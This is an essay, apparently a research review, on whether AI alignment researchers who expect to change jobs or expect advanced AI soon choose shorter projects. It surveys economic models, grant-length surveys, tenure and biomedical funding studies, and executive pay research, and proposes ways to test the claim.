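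The firm decides whether to allow long projects, and the manager must then make an effort to find a good project. A manager who finds nothing good can propose a bad project, which the firm can't tell from a good one. A short project shows its result before the firm has to pay the manager, but a long project gives only a rough early sign of how it will turn out.

Because the early sign is unreliable, the firm has to offer a larger reward for good news to make the search worth the manager's effort. But a larger reward gives managers more reason to gamble on a bad project, so the firm must also pay them more for admitting that they found nothing. Supervising long projects therefore costs the firm more, and the extra money goes to the managers. Even talented managers prefer long projects, although a short one would show their talent sooner.

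A firm should insist on short projects unless the long ones are worth enough to cover their extra cost. When firms compete for managers whose talent nobody yet knows, the firms that use short projects also attract better managers on average. In the model, small firms choose short projects in both periods, the largest firms choose long ones in both, and medium-sized firms choose short projects in the first period and long ones in the second.

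An AI lab has much the same problem. A manager can't easily tell whether someone two years into a ten-year agenda is making slow progress or none. Half-year papers give the manager something to judge, so a lab might prefer them even if everyone expects to stay for a long time. A lab might also start new researchers on short projects and allow longer ones once it knows how good they are. At a fast-growing company, where the average employee has been there for only about a year, that policy alone would produce a lot of short projects. They would then be explained mostly by how long researchers had already been there, rather than by how much longer they expected to stay.

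Thakor's assumptions don't fit research perfectly, because he assumes that managers want money, while many alignment researchers choose the field because they care about the outcome. In a survey of financial executives that Manso cites, most said they would reject a valuable project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast. This seems to conflict with Thakor's claim that managers prefer long projects, but the executives were responding to the stock market, so their answers don't show which projects they would prefer without that pressure.

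Projects also often outlast the people who start them. Thakor notes that drug research often takes more than ten years to pay off and telecommunications networks more than fifteen, while the median American employee has been in their job for 4.6 years. That figure counts only time in the job so far, but many people who begin such projects still won't be there at the end. Companies run them anyway, presumably because they own the work and can assign someone else to continue it.

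### Leaving a job and the arrival of advanced AI

A project can also lose its value while the researcher stays in the job. Thakor quotes Mark Roe, a law professor, who observed that a retailer shouldn't invest in new shops if internet sales are about to replace them. Many alignment researchers similarly worry that very advanced AI might arrive before they finish. It could then do the research itself, or it might be too late for the results to help.

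Suppose this happens at a constant yearly rate μ and makes unfinished work worthless. The expected value of a result due at time *t* becomes

*v* · e^(−μ*t*) · [S(*t*) + *p* · (1 − S(*t*))]

With no portability, this reduces to *v* · e^(−(λ+μ)*t*), so only the sum of the leaving rate and the AI arrival rate matters. For a researcher who has a leaving rate of 0.20 a year and ignores AI arrival, the break-even value of the four-year project is 11.7 papers. The break-even value is the same for one who will never leave but thinks advanced AI will arrive at a rate of 0.20 a year. Both would choose the same projects, so an observer could not tell from their choices which one expected to leave and which one expected advanced AI.

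Forecasts of when AI will arrive could easily affect project choice more than expected job changes do. Someone who sees a 50% chance of AI arriving within five years has a μ of about 0.14, while the leaving rate implied by 80% two-year retention is 0.11. Together they raise the break-even value to 12.9. A permanent contract would remove only the part of this effect that comes from leaving, which is the smaller part.

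A researcher who can take a project to a new job can continue it after the current job ends, but advanced AI could still make the work unnecessary or too late. With full portability, the break-even value falls to 8 for the researcher who might leave, but stays at 11.7 for the one who expects advanced AI. Letting researchers take their work with them should therefore lengthen their projects if they choose short ones because they expect to change jobs, but make little difference if the reason is their AI forecasts.

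Comparing mathematicians with people who study company models would be an unfair test, because the two groups differ in temperament and training as well as in how much of their work they can take to another job. Random assignment would be best. Without it, a study could follow the same people before and after a lab relaxed its rules on what departing staff can keep. If their projects became longer while their forecasts of when they would leave stayed the same, that would be good evidence for the claim.

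Changes in contracts and forecasts could also help separate the effects of λ and μ. A longer contract lowers λ for the people who receive it but doesn't change μ. A surprising advance in AI should raise μ for everyone who takes it seriously, including people with permanent jobs. If permanent staff moved to quick projects after such an advance, expecting to leave would be a poor explanation. But the advance could also start a hiring boom, which would raise λ too. A survey would therefore need separate questions about how long researchers expect to stay in their jobs and when they expect advanced AI.

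If capable AI systems can take up unfinished research agendas, the arrival of those systems would not destroy all of the agendas' value. But the work that stays useful after they arrive may not be the work that a researcher can take to a new job. A theorist would easily take half-formed intuitions to a new employer, but those intuitions might be little use to an AI system. A well-documented set of experiments that belongs to a company might be useful to an AI system there, even though the researcher couldn't take it elsewhere.

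## Experiments that vary the time people expect to have

The ideal test would set the length of each researcher's contract by lottery. The closest existing experiments either ask professors what they would do with an imaginary grant or have people play the role of managers in a lab study.

### Longer grants for professors

Funders often hope longer grants will make researchers bolder. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American funder of biomedical research, gave this reason when it extended its grants from five years to seven. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested the idea with a survey. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 American universities with large research budgets, and analysed the answers of 4,175 of them, in fields from engineering to history. Of these, 59% had tenure, a permanent post that a university can't easily end.

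Each professor imagined suddenly receiving a grant to spend on any research they liked. The survey randomly set the amount between $100,000 and $2 million and the length between two and ten years, with no extensions. The professors then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

The first two columns of the table show Myers and Tham's estimates of how often professors would pick each option with an average grant. The last column applies their regression to a grant of six years instead of two, which are the contract lengths in the ideal trial described earlier.

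| Change to their research | Without tenure | With tenure | Effect of six years instead of two, all professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase speed | 40% | 30% | −6 points |
| Pursue riskier projects | 47% | 59% | +1 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 31% | 34% | +1 |
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 63% | 62% | +2 |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 20% | 16% | +2 |

The regression has the form

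P(choosing an option) = α + β₁ ln(amount) + β₂ ln(length)

For speed, β₂ is −0.056, with a standard error of 0.015. Tripling the length therefore lowers the probability by 0.056 × ln 3, or about 6 percentage points. The other four effects in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero. Because everyone had to pick exactly two options, the figures measure only how priorities shift, and a professor who wanted to do more of everything could not report that.

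Six years instead of two is also a much bigger change than funders usually make. Myers and Tham estimate that changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30% has effects of only 1 to 2 percentage points. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health introduced grants roughly 30% longer and 15% smaller than its usual ones. Myers and Tham estimate that receiving one of these instead of a standard grant would change the probability of any choice by about 1 percentage point.

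Only 3.3% of the professors they emailed completed the survey, which would normally be a serious worry. But they randomly varied the rewards and reminders, and completion ranged from 1.9% among people who got neither to 4.5% among those who got the most. This let them check whether more reluctant professors would have answered differently, and they found no sign of it. The paper may not have been peer reviewed, since RePEc's *Kyle Roy Myers*, a catalogue page for one of its two authors, lists it only as a 2023 working paper.

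None of the five options is a longer project, which is the main problem for the present question. A professor who wants to "increase speed" might drop a ten-year project for a quick one, or might hire an assistant and finish the same project in eight years. Less focus on speed is consistent with choosing projects that take longer to pay off, but it could also just mean that professors feel less rushed. Myers and Tham think the reduced focus shows that much of the racing in science is for money, which a longer grant makes less urgent.

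A professor also keeps their job when a grant ends. On average, these professors already had about $431,000 of guaranteed research money for the next five years and expected to raise another $549,000. If the imaginary grant ran out halfway through a project, many could have paid for the rest from other funds. In the earlier model's terms, portability was high, so a deadline should have little effect. The small effects are therefore weak evidence about someone who would lose their model access, colleagues and salary on the same day.

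### Why a longer grant might need a secure job

On average, longer grants did not make professors noticeably more willing to take risks, but the effect differed between those with and without tenure. Myers and Tham used a machine-learning method to look for characteristics that changed the effect of grant length, and tenure was the best predictor of whether a longer grant encouraged risk-taking. A second method gave a similar result. It estimated that a grant of six years instead of two makes tenured professors about 5 points more likely to choose riskier projects and other professors about 6 points less likely. The second figure is surprising, and I wouldn't rely on it much, but it doesn't support the idea that longer grants make people in insecure jobs more willing to take risks.

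Professors outside the tenure track had contracts averaging about two and a half years, and tenure-track professors had, on average, about the same time left before their tenure decision. Both deadlines come well before the end of a six-year grant. If someone must impress a committee in two and a half years, extending their grant from six years to ten may not change what they should do first. The problem is similar to the earlier example of reorganisations at OpenAI, where guaranteeing the job did little for a project that the lab was likely to cancel, except that here the funder guarantees the project's money and the researcher may lose the job.

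For alignment, this suggests that a five-year grant to someone on a one-year contract might produce about the same work as a two-year grant. To encourage longer projects, the funder would also have to make sure that the job lasted or that the researcher could take the money elsewhere. Independent researchers who live on a single grant lose their job when the grant ends, so the results from professors are a poor guide to how these researchers would respond.

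Job security is a plausible reason why longer grants affect tenured professors differently, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The survey assigned grant lengths at random but couldn't do the same for tenure, and tenured professors are usually older, better known, and have already passed a selection process. Myers and Tham mention reputation and resources, alongside job security, as possible reasons for the difference. Narayanan's theory would also predict a difference, since an established researcher has less need for another quick success.

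The same caution applies to the first two columns of the table. When average grant length is the same, professors without tenure choose speed 10 points more often than those with tenure, and riskier projects 12 points less often. To reduce the focus on speed by 10 points through grant length alone, a funder would have to make the grant about six times as long. If job security explained the whole gap, it would matter far more than the length of any realistic grant. But some of the gap probably comes from differences in age and temperament, and some from the upcoming tenure decision, which would encourage quick results even from professors who expected to get tenure.

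### What an extra year is worth

In a second experiment, the same professors saw the length and amount of one imaginary grant, and only the length of a longer one. They said how much money the longer grant would have to offer for them to like both equally. On average, the shorter grant offered $782,000 over 3.5 years, and they wanted $607,000 over eight years to match it. They would therefore give up a little over a fifth of the money to have 4.5 more years to spend the rest.

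Myers and Tham assume that the value of a grant of amount *A* and length *D* is proportional to

*A*^γ · *D*^(1−γ)

A higher γ means that money matters more relative to time. If two grants are equally valuable, the ratio of the longer grant's amount to the shorter one's is

*A*₂ / *A*₁ = (*D*₁ / *D*₂)^((1−γ)/γ)

The paper estimates γ at 0.77, which makes a one-year extension of a 3.5-year grant worth about 7% of the grant's money to the professors, or $57,000 for an average grant. Excluding the professors most willing to give up money for time lowers this figure, to as little as $34,000. The paper's rounded estimate is $50,000. The professors value a 1% increase in money three to four times as much as a 1% increase in time.

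If short grants were stopping many professors from starting long projects they cared about, they would probably pay more than this for an extra year. But the extra year comes with no extra money, so stretching $782,000 from 3.5 years to 4.5 cuts the yearly budget from about $223,000 to $174,000, which could mean dismissing an assistant. An extra year on an employment contract normally includes another year's salary, so a lab researcher could value it much more.

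Professors who expect more difficulty raising money also value extra time more. The third who expected to raise the least per hour of fundraising would give up about $72,000 for another year, compared with $47,000 for the third who expected to raise the most. This fits the idea that a grant's end date matters less to people who can easily replace the grant.

Myers and Tham conclude from these differences that the design of grants probably affects who applies more than what recipients do. This is an inference, since nobody in either experiment had to apply for anything. If it is right, a funder who offered ten-year alignment grants might get more long projects mainly because people who already wanted to do them would apply. The funder might be happy with this selection effect.

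### Experiments on managers

Two studies from the 1990s are closer to the claim because they concern changing employers. *Managerial Time Horizons and Interfirm Mobility* (Mannix and Loewenstein, 1993) used experiments to study how movement between firms relates to how far ahead managers look. *The Effects of Interfirm Mobility and Individual versus Group Decision Making* (Mannix and Loewenstein, 1994) also compared managers deciding alone with managers deciding in groups. This comparison matters for alignment because research teams often choose projects together. A team member who expects to stay could argue for a long project that a colleague about to leave would not have chosen alone.

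An experiment of this kind can't show how much of their unfinished work people really lose when they leave, because the experimenter decides what happens to a player's investments after a move. If the rules give all later profits to the next manager, the experimenter has set the portability of unfinished work to zero. Players who then choose quick projects show that they understand the rules and care about their own winnings. For alignment researchers, portability is one of the main unknowns.

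Other laboratory work varies how people are paid instead of how long they stay. *Behavioral Consequences of Corporate Incentives and Long-Term Bonuses* describes an experiment in which participants made investment decisions under four pay schemes. When the scheme changed, participants changed their behaviour as economic theory predicted. The results also suggested that badly structured contracts made them more short-sighted. So, at least in a game with clear rules, the way people are paid can make them favour the short term even if they aren't about to leave.

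Myers and Tham cite Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013) as laboratory confirmation that long-term rewards can encourage people to take risks. Like Manso's related theory of exploration, this is evidence about risk, not payoff horizon.

Laboratory games also tend to be short, and many use students as participants. Waiting until the last round of a game is a small sacrifice compared with spending four years on a theory that may fail. Players also usually know roughly how much they could earn from each option, whereas alignment researchers disagree about whether the slow agendas will ever work. Games can therefore provide evidence that people respond to a deadline when everything else is clear, but not of how large the response would be in a research career.

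### A survey of alignment researchers

A field experiment with real grants would be better than a survey about imaginary ones, but Myers and Tham judged it too expensive. The median grant at the universities they studied was $300,000 over three years, so giving one to each of their 4,175 respondents would have cost about $1.25 billion. A survey of alignment researchers using their method would cost very little by comparison.

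The survey would need a different question, however. Half the researchers could imagine having a guaranteed job for two years and the other half for six, with everyone choosing from the same five options. If the effect on speed were as large as the 6 points estimated for professors, the survey would need about 1,900 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting it, more than most surveys of alignment researchers could expect to get.

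A survey asking researchers what they would work on, and when they would expect the main result, could require far fewer people. If their answers typically differed from the average by about two years (an invented figure), about 125 respondents would give the same chance of detecting a one-year difference between the groups. The survey could also vary the length of the funding separately from the length of the job, to test whether a longer job is much use without longer funding, or the reverse.

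The answers would still be predictions about imaginary jobs, and people may be wrong about what they would do. Each researcher should see only one contract length, because someone asked about both two years and six would easily guess the survey's purpose and might name the project that seemed sensible instead of the one they would really choose.

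## Career records of scientists and managers

Career records show what people did when their own jobs or pay gave them more or less reason to plan ahead, whereas surveys ask about hypothetical grants. However, the changes in jobs and pay were not randomly assigned. The best records cover American professors, biomedical scientists on different kinds of grant, and company executives.

### Professors before and after tenure

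An American university usually hires a new professor for a trial period of several years, then either makes the post permanent or ends it. Late in the trial, a professor may be sure of only another year in the job, while one whose post has been made permanent can expect decades. If expecting to leave soon makes people choose quick projects, professors should favour quick work as the decision approaches and slower work once their post is permanent.

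Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines who won tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before the decision to five years after. On average, the professors' yearly number of papers rose steeply and peaked the year before tenure. The pattern was the same whether they won tenure six or fourteen years after their doctorate, so age is a poor explanation for it.

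Output then stayed near its peak in the ten disciplines that mostly organise research in laboratories, such as biology and chemistry. It fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, where people more often work alone or in small groups.

If professors choose shorter projects as a tenure decision approaches, they should publish more papers before it. But wanting to impress the tenure committee would also lead them to publish more. Publication counts don't show how long each project took, and a professor can publish more by working longer hours, joining colleagues' projects or splitting one result into several papers.

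Mathematics is the closest of the 15 disciplines to agent foundations, so the fall in output there is relevant. Mathematicians with permanent jobs may have turned to problems that take years, or they may just have done less research. A ten-year project begun at the tenure decision would be only half finished when the count stopped, and if it had produced no papers by then, the count could not distinguish it from a lack of research.

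In laboratory sciences, giving the lead scientist a permanent job may not be enough to lengthen projects. The research blog Nintil points out that tenure pays a professor's salary but not for materials or assistants, and that the professor's students need good publications to get ahead. A professor who has thirty years left in the job may therefore keep running projects that suit students who will leave within three years. An alignment team that depends on short-term fellows could have the same problem even if its leader stays for a decade.

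### More novelty and fewer hits

Tripodi and colleagues also classified a paper as novel if the most unusual pairs of journals in its reference list occurred together less often than chance would predict. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its subfield and year.

After tenure, the share of novel papers rose and the share of hits fell. Among papers by the same professor in the same subfield, those from after tenure were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel. Comparing papers in the same journal reduced the difference to 0.7 points. With about 400,000 papers, even differences this small are statistically clear, but they reflect only a slight change in how professors work.

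Novelty showed no obvious sharp break at tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues don't claim that tenure caused the increase. A gradual rise could come from experience or a wider circle of collaborators. But tenure would produce roughly the same trend if professors started slow new projects at different times and took years to publish the results, so the shape of the trend doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations.

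The study's data on topics are more useful. Tripodi and colleagues grouped each professor's papers by the references they shared. In the five years after tenure, about two-thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic, about a third dropped an old one, and almost all kept at least one. Professors would probably take up some new topics in any ten years of a career, so tenure can't explain the whole two-thirds figure. Still, people with permanent jobs tended to add new work while keeping at least some of the old. A more secure alignment researcher might similarly start one slow project alongside several quick ones, and a study that sorted people into "short-term" and "long-term" researchers would miss the change.

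To see whether the patterns were specific to tenure, Tripodi and colleagues compared the professors with several other groups:

- people who had finished doctorates in the same subfield and year but had not won tenure by the end of the study
- people with similar American doctorates who had moved to Britain, Germany or France
- people with similar doctorates who worked for American government organisations, such as national laboratories
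- staff at two large universities whose jobs were not eligible for tenure

None of these groups showed the sharp change in publication rates, which makes it more likely that the tenure decision itself affects how much professors publish. But these comparisons don't show whether novelty would have risen without tenure, because they look only at the number of papers.

The government scientists are probably the most similar of these groups to alignment researchers at companies, since both have salaries and no single decision that makes or ends a career. The government scientists' output changed smoothly, so a similar study of alignment researchers might find no sudden change in output even if they did choose shorter projects when they expected to leave.

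Everyone in the main sample won tenure, so the sample excludes any professors who lost their jobs because they spent the years before tenure on a slow project. Excluding them would make those years look more productive than they were for professors in general.

### Long support for elite scientists

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives a small number of biomedical scientists something closer to a long, secure post. It chooses people rather than specific projects, and its first review is lenient. According to Nintil, it renews more than 80% of its appointments, for a median of 16 years of support, and gives those it doesn't renew two years of reduced funding. The main National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants fund specific proposals, and renewal depends much more on results.

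Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether the Howard Hughes arrangement changes what scientists do. They studied 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. Because the two groups differed, they gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled Howard Hughes appointees in such things as earlier publications, funding and career stage. They then compared the change in each group's output:

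effect = (H_after − H_before) − (N_after − N_before)

H is the average output of the Howard Hughes scientists and N is the weighted average for the others. Subtracting the change in N removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general increase in publishing. The result still includes any difference that would have grown anyway, for example if the institute had picked people whose output was about to rise.

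After appointment, the Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's own least cited earlier paper. Talent alone would explain more highly cited papers, but since the scientists also had more flops, they were probably trying harder things, as Manso's theory of exploration predicts.

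Nintil argues that the study can't rule out selection. Before they were appointed, the Howard Hughes scientists already had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers, on average, as the comparison group. The study's statistical model explained only 16% of the variation in who was appointed, and the institute interviews its candidates, so its judges had information that wasn't in the model. The size of the effect also depends on the method. Another estimate in the same study, less vulnerable to existing trends, puts the increase in top-1% papers at 43%.

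Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to move into new topics. But they note that the two groups' topics were about equally novel beforehand, and that universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists couldn't apply on their own. Nintil replies that universities would nominate adventurous people anyway if they knew the institute favored them. Both points are reasonable, and without random appointments it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from selection.

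Even if the Howard Hughes appointment caused the whole effect, nobody could tell which part of it mattered, because the scientists received money, time, prestige and the freedom to change direction all at once. Myers and Tham's survey varied the length of a hypothetical grant separately from its size, and length had little effect on professors' willingness to take risks. This gives some reason to doubt that time alone explains the Howard Hughes results, though people may respond differently to a real appointment than to a hypothetical grant.

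The NIH's Pioneer Award, like Howard Hughes funding, gives selected scientists a lot of freedom, but it lasts up to five years and provides less money, about $700,000 a year against roughly $1 million. Nintil reviews an evaluation of the first 35 winners, which included outside experts' ratings of their best papers. On most measures, their work was about as good as that of Howard Hughes scientists and better than that of similar people on ordinary NIH grants. If a five-year award can do nearly as well as Howard Hughes support, which often lasts 16 years, the length of that support is unlikely to be the main reason for its success. But the Pioneer winners were highly selected, and many could have expected to find other funding after five years.

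The Pioneer winners' papers also took longer to appear than the comparison group's, one of the few signs in these studies that better-supported scientists did slower work. But the winners' freedom, money or taste for difficult problems could explain the delay as easily as the length of the award.

According to an earlier report on the award, about 80% of unsuccessful applicants pursued their idea at least in part, using other grants or working without funding, and 24% pursued it completely. Most of them therefore found some way to start this kind of work without a special award. It is less clear whether they could finish, since "at least in part" might mean one preliminary experiment.

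### When risky work shortens the funding

The choice of project can also affect how long someone's funding lasts, as NIH grants show. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, analysed 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015. At the end of each cycle, the scientist could apply for another. A laboratory that can't win outside funding may have to close, and its head may lose their job.

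Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth, adjusting for differences between scientists, grants and institutions. They report the gap in renewal rates and the proportional fall, so readers can estimate both rates.

| Measure of risk | Least risky tenth renewed | Most risky tenth renewed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results at either extreme, breakthroughs or failures | 46% | 37% | 9.5 points |
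| Work that challenges existing knowledge | 45% | 34% | 11.1 points |
| A move away from the scientist's earlier research | 45% | 38% | 6.9 points |
| A topic unlike those of others in the field | 42% | 38% | 4.0 points |

These gaps are large enough to matter to a career. If each cycle lasts five years and the chance of renewal never changes, a scientist with a 46% chance can expect about 4.3 more years of funding after the present cycle. A scientist who takes the riskier project, and so has a 37% chance, can expect about 2.9.

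This would complicate any study that compared people on long and short funding. Some scientists would have short funding *because* they had chosen risky projects, so the people with the longest funding could be doing the safest work. Such a study could miss a real effect of job security, or even find the opposite effect. A study of an AI lab might have the same problem if researchers on slow or risky projects were more likely to lose their jobs.

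The penalty for risk was larger for inexperienced scientists and in newer areas of research. But novel grants were more likely to be renewed than conventional ones. Using novelty to measure risk would therefore wrongly suggest that the NIH rewards risk-taking, which it penalizes on these four measures. Neither finding is about time, since Azoulay and Greenblatt didn't measure how long scientists expected to wait for results.

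Azoulay and Greenblatt judged riskiness from what the first cycle produced, and assumed that the research remained about as risky in later cycles. Some of the penalty may therefore be a response to disappointing results, which reviewers could reasonably hold against a grant. They accept that some penalty may be sensible. But when risky grants did win renewal, patents cited their papers more often than papers from safer renewed grants, which suggests that reviewers had held the risky grants to a higher standard. The study is an observational working paper and covers only people who had already won a grant. If reviewers also reject risky proposals at the start, the full penalty would be larger.

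Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands didn't constrain them. Some would pursue more ambitious research or move to new topics. The researchers already had jobs, so the terms of their next grant may matter more to them than how long they expect to stay in those jobs.

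### Chief executives in their final years

The career records closest to this question are those of company executives. Lerner and Wulf (2006) report in *Innovation and Incentives* that Dechow and Sloan (1991) found firms spent less on research and development during a chief executive's last years in office, unless the chief executive owned a lot of the company's shares.

Both parts of this result fit the simple leaving model. Research spending lowers profits now and pays off later, so a departing executive bears the cost and misses the benefit. An executive who owns shares can keep part of the benefit after leaving, which makes the project more portable.

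However, a firm in trouble might both cut research and replace its chief executive, and an executive who owns many shares may be a founder who cares about the firm for reasons other than the shares. Total spending also doesn't show whether a firm cut long projects more than short ones. Finally, a retiring chief executive may need nothing more from the research, whereas an alignment researcher who leaves a job usually moves to another in the field and still wants the problem solved.

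### Executives who can soon sell their shares

Other research on managers looks at how soon they get paid rather than how soon they leave. Companies often give executives shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, that *vest* several years later. Until then, the executive can't sell the shares or use the options. As the vesting date approaches, the executive has more reason to care about this year's share price.

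Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013), in *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, studied 2,047 American firms between 2006 and 2010. They compared years in which a lot of the chief executive's equity was due to vest with years in which little was. Moving from the 25th percentile of vesting equity to the 75th lowered the yearly growth of research spending by 0.11% of the firm's total assets. That is 37% of the average growth in research spending, but only about 2% of average research spending, or roughly $1 million a year.

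This is better evidence than most comparisons of pay because boards had set the vesting dates several years earlier, so conditions in the year of vesting were unlikely to have determined them. A board could still have scheduled vesting for years when it expected few good investments. Edmans and colleagues answer that firms with more vesting equity were also more likely to meet or just beat analysts' profit forecasts, but no more likely to beat them by a wide margin. One would expect this pattern if executives were trying to raise the share price, but it is less clear why a shortage of good investments would produce it.

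A change in accounting rules had a larger effect. *Do top executives behave myopically?* (Sautner, 2016) describes a study by Sautner and Tomislav Ladika. In December 2004, American regulators announced that companies would have to count stock options as an expense, including options already awarded but not yet vested. Companies could avoid the expense on those older options by letting them vest immediately, and more than 700 did. On average, this saved them the equivalent of 23% of their net income and shortened their executives' incentive horizon by 80%.

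Firms that accelerated the vesting of a larger share of their options then cut investment more. Increasing that share by one standard deviation reduced total investment by 41% of its previous average, or $14 million for the median firm. Chief executives exercised three times as many options as before and sold most of the resulting shares. Their voluntary departure rate rose from 6.9% to 11%.

The new rule applied to every firm, but each firm decided whether to accelerate. A firm that badly wanted to protect its reported profits might have cut investment anyway, so the decision to accelerate isn't as good as random assignment.

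The extra departures are probably too few to explain much of the cut. If the two figures are yearly rates, they would raise the break-even value of a four-year project in the simple leaving model from about 9.1 papers to 9.9, an increase of less than a tenth, even with no portability. The chance to sell options immediately is a better explanation. It gave executives a reason to prefer quick profits whether or not they planned to leave, and those who did leave could go before the harm from the cut became obvious.

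Being able to take pay to a new job may affect project choice differently from being able to take work. An executive who resigns loses unvested options but keeps vested ones. Ladika and Sautner's executives invested less when they could suddenly take all their pay with them. Under the leaving model, however, researchers who can take their work with them should choose longer projects. A lab that wanted more slow research might therefore let departing staff keep their code and data but make them wait longer for their shares.

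These results are hard to apply to alignment researchers because a chief executive can raise this year's profits by cutting a research budget, but a researcher barely affects the share price by choosing a six-month project over a six-year one. Shares that are about to vest probably mainly affect when a researcher leaves. Someone might stay until the vesting date and then resign, which would make their remaining tenure unusually easy to predict.

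### Pay for the people who choose projects

Heads of research are a closer match, because choosing projects is part of their job. Lerner and Wulf studied about 140 large American firms that reported what they paid their head of corporate research. Between 1988 and 1998, these managers' long-term pay, such as restricted shares and options, rose from 39% to 87% of their cash pay.

Lerner and Wulf found that, in firms with a central research organisation, more long-term pay for the head of research was associated with more heavily cited patents. They found no consistent pattern in firms where research was spread across divisions. They also found no link between patent quality and the long-term pay of finance chiefs or heads of human resources. If successful firms were just paying all their managers more in shares, the link should have appeared for those executives too.

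Lerner and Wulf could not tell whether better-paid heads chose better projects or hired better people, and patent citations measure the quality of work, not how long it took. But the difference between centralised and decentralised firms suggests that incentives matter most for the person with authority over projects, such as the head of alignment at a lab that assigns work from the top.

Eng and Shackell (2001), cited by Lerner and Wulf, found no evidence that long-term performance plans for senior managers affected research spending, once they accounted for how much of the firm large investors owned.

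People whose jobs depend on one project may also keep it going for too long. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) compared 235 cancer drugs from young biotechnology companies and established pharmaceutical firms. The young companies were much more likely to move a drug from the first phase of human trials to the second, but these drugs were less likely to reach later stages or win approval. Guedj and Scharfstein attribute this to the interests of managers whose company has only one product. A small alignment organisation built around a single agenda could have a similar problem, since abandoning the agenda might put everyone there out of work, and this insecurity could give them a reason to prolong the project.

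### When staff can leave easily

*The Disciplining Effect of Labor Mobility on Managerial Myopia* (Hass, Hribar and Kalogirou, 2018) found that, in a large sample of American firms, firms made fewer decisions that sacrificed the long term to meet short-term targets where workers could move more easily. If changing jobs made everyone more short-sighted, these firms should have made more such decisions. The association was stronger in industries with specialised workers, fewer unions and more competition.

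Hass and colleagues also used changes in property transfer taxes. A higher tax makes it more expensive to sell a house and move for a new job, but has little to do with whether a firm has good long-term projects. The results were consistent with the main finding, which makes it less likely that the finding arose just because well-run industries happen to have mobile workers.

A plausible explanation is that firms avoid short-sighted decisions because they fear losing staff who can easily go elsewhere. This doesn't contradict the claim about alignment researchers, because Hass and colleagues studied what employers choose when workers could leave, while the claim is about what workers choose when they expect to leave. A lab might protect a slow research programme to keep its researchers, even as some of them avoided the slowest projects because they expected to move anyway.

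AI labs seem to have the features that strengthened the association, since they employ specialised people and compete hard for them. When DeepMind's turn towards Gemini made the lab less appealing to some of its researchers, they had other labs to join. A lab that wanted to keep such people would have a reason to allow long-horizon work. Making it expensive to leave, for example through large grants of unvested shares, might therefore lengthen researchers' stays but weaken their power to insist on slow projects.

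However, an industry with high mobility, where people can easily leave, can still have low turnover if employers treat them well enough that they stay. The study also covers operating decisions in all kinds of firms, so it is only weak evidence about how a lab would treat one research team.

### How much applies to salaried alignment researchers

The table separates the findings about time in a job from those about pay, funding or bargaining power.

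| Evidence | What varied | Is this job length? | Main obstacle to applying it to alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripodi and colleagues | Permanent job after a trial period | Yes, mixed with evaluation | Labs have no single decision that secures a career |
| Dechow and Sloan | Nearness of a chief executive's departure | Yes | Executives control budgets and may be retiring |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Long, generous and flexible funding | Partly | The scientists were an elite who ran their own laboratories |
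| Azoulay and Greenblatt | Riskiness of the research | No, it affects the length of funding | Salaried staff rarely depend on renewing one grant |
| Edmans and colleagues | Amount of equity about to vest | No, timing of pay | One researcher's project barely affects the share price |
| Sautner | Early vesting of options | No, though departures rose | Researchers can't cut a company's investment to raise profits |
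| Lerner and Wulf | Long-term pay for heads of research | No, form of pay | It applies to research leaders more than to their staff |
| Hass and colleagues | How easily workers can move | No, employers' response to mobility | It covers firms' general decisions |

Dechow and Sloan's result deserves the most weight because it concerns people approaching the end of a job and includes the exception for share owners that the leaving model predicts. It makes the claim more believable when applied to someone who runs a lab's alignment research, can choose its projects and expects to leave soon. For other researchers, it supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

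A similar study of alignment researchers could compare the projects each person started in their last year at a lab with those they started earlier in the same job, which would control for differences in temperament between researchers. The best cases would be departures that people knew about well in advance, such as the end of a fixed contract or a long-planned return to a university. As in the ideal trial, researchers' original plans would be better evidence than their publications.

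## What AI labs reward and allow researchers to publish

A researcher who expects to change jobs soon has a practical reason to want work the next employer can read, such as a published paper. An employer usually can't read two years of half-finished work done inside another company, because that company keeps it confidential. *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay by an engineer who worked there for about a year from May 2024, describes a company so secretive that he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on.

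Researchers who expect to leave soon may choose shorter projects even when their work is easy to take with them, as in mathematics, because they may want a finished paper before applying for the next job.

The evidence that employers pay attention to papers is indirect. The essay *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 paper that found moves from universities to industry were especially common among highly cited researchers about five years into their careers. Companies may be looking at citation records, or they may find talented people in other ways, and those people are also highly cited.

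### Reputations without papers

Anthropic doesn't insist on formal papers. On its hiring page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it tells applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé. About half its technical staff joined with no previous experience in machine learning. Anthropic also presents its research fellows' safety projects on two company blogs.

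Blog posts and code don't necessarily help researchers with slow projects, though. They often take less time than a formal paper, so someone about to look for a job could finish several small projects and show all of them. Personal contacts are more useful to someone with a slow project, because a former colleague can vouch for unfinished work.

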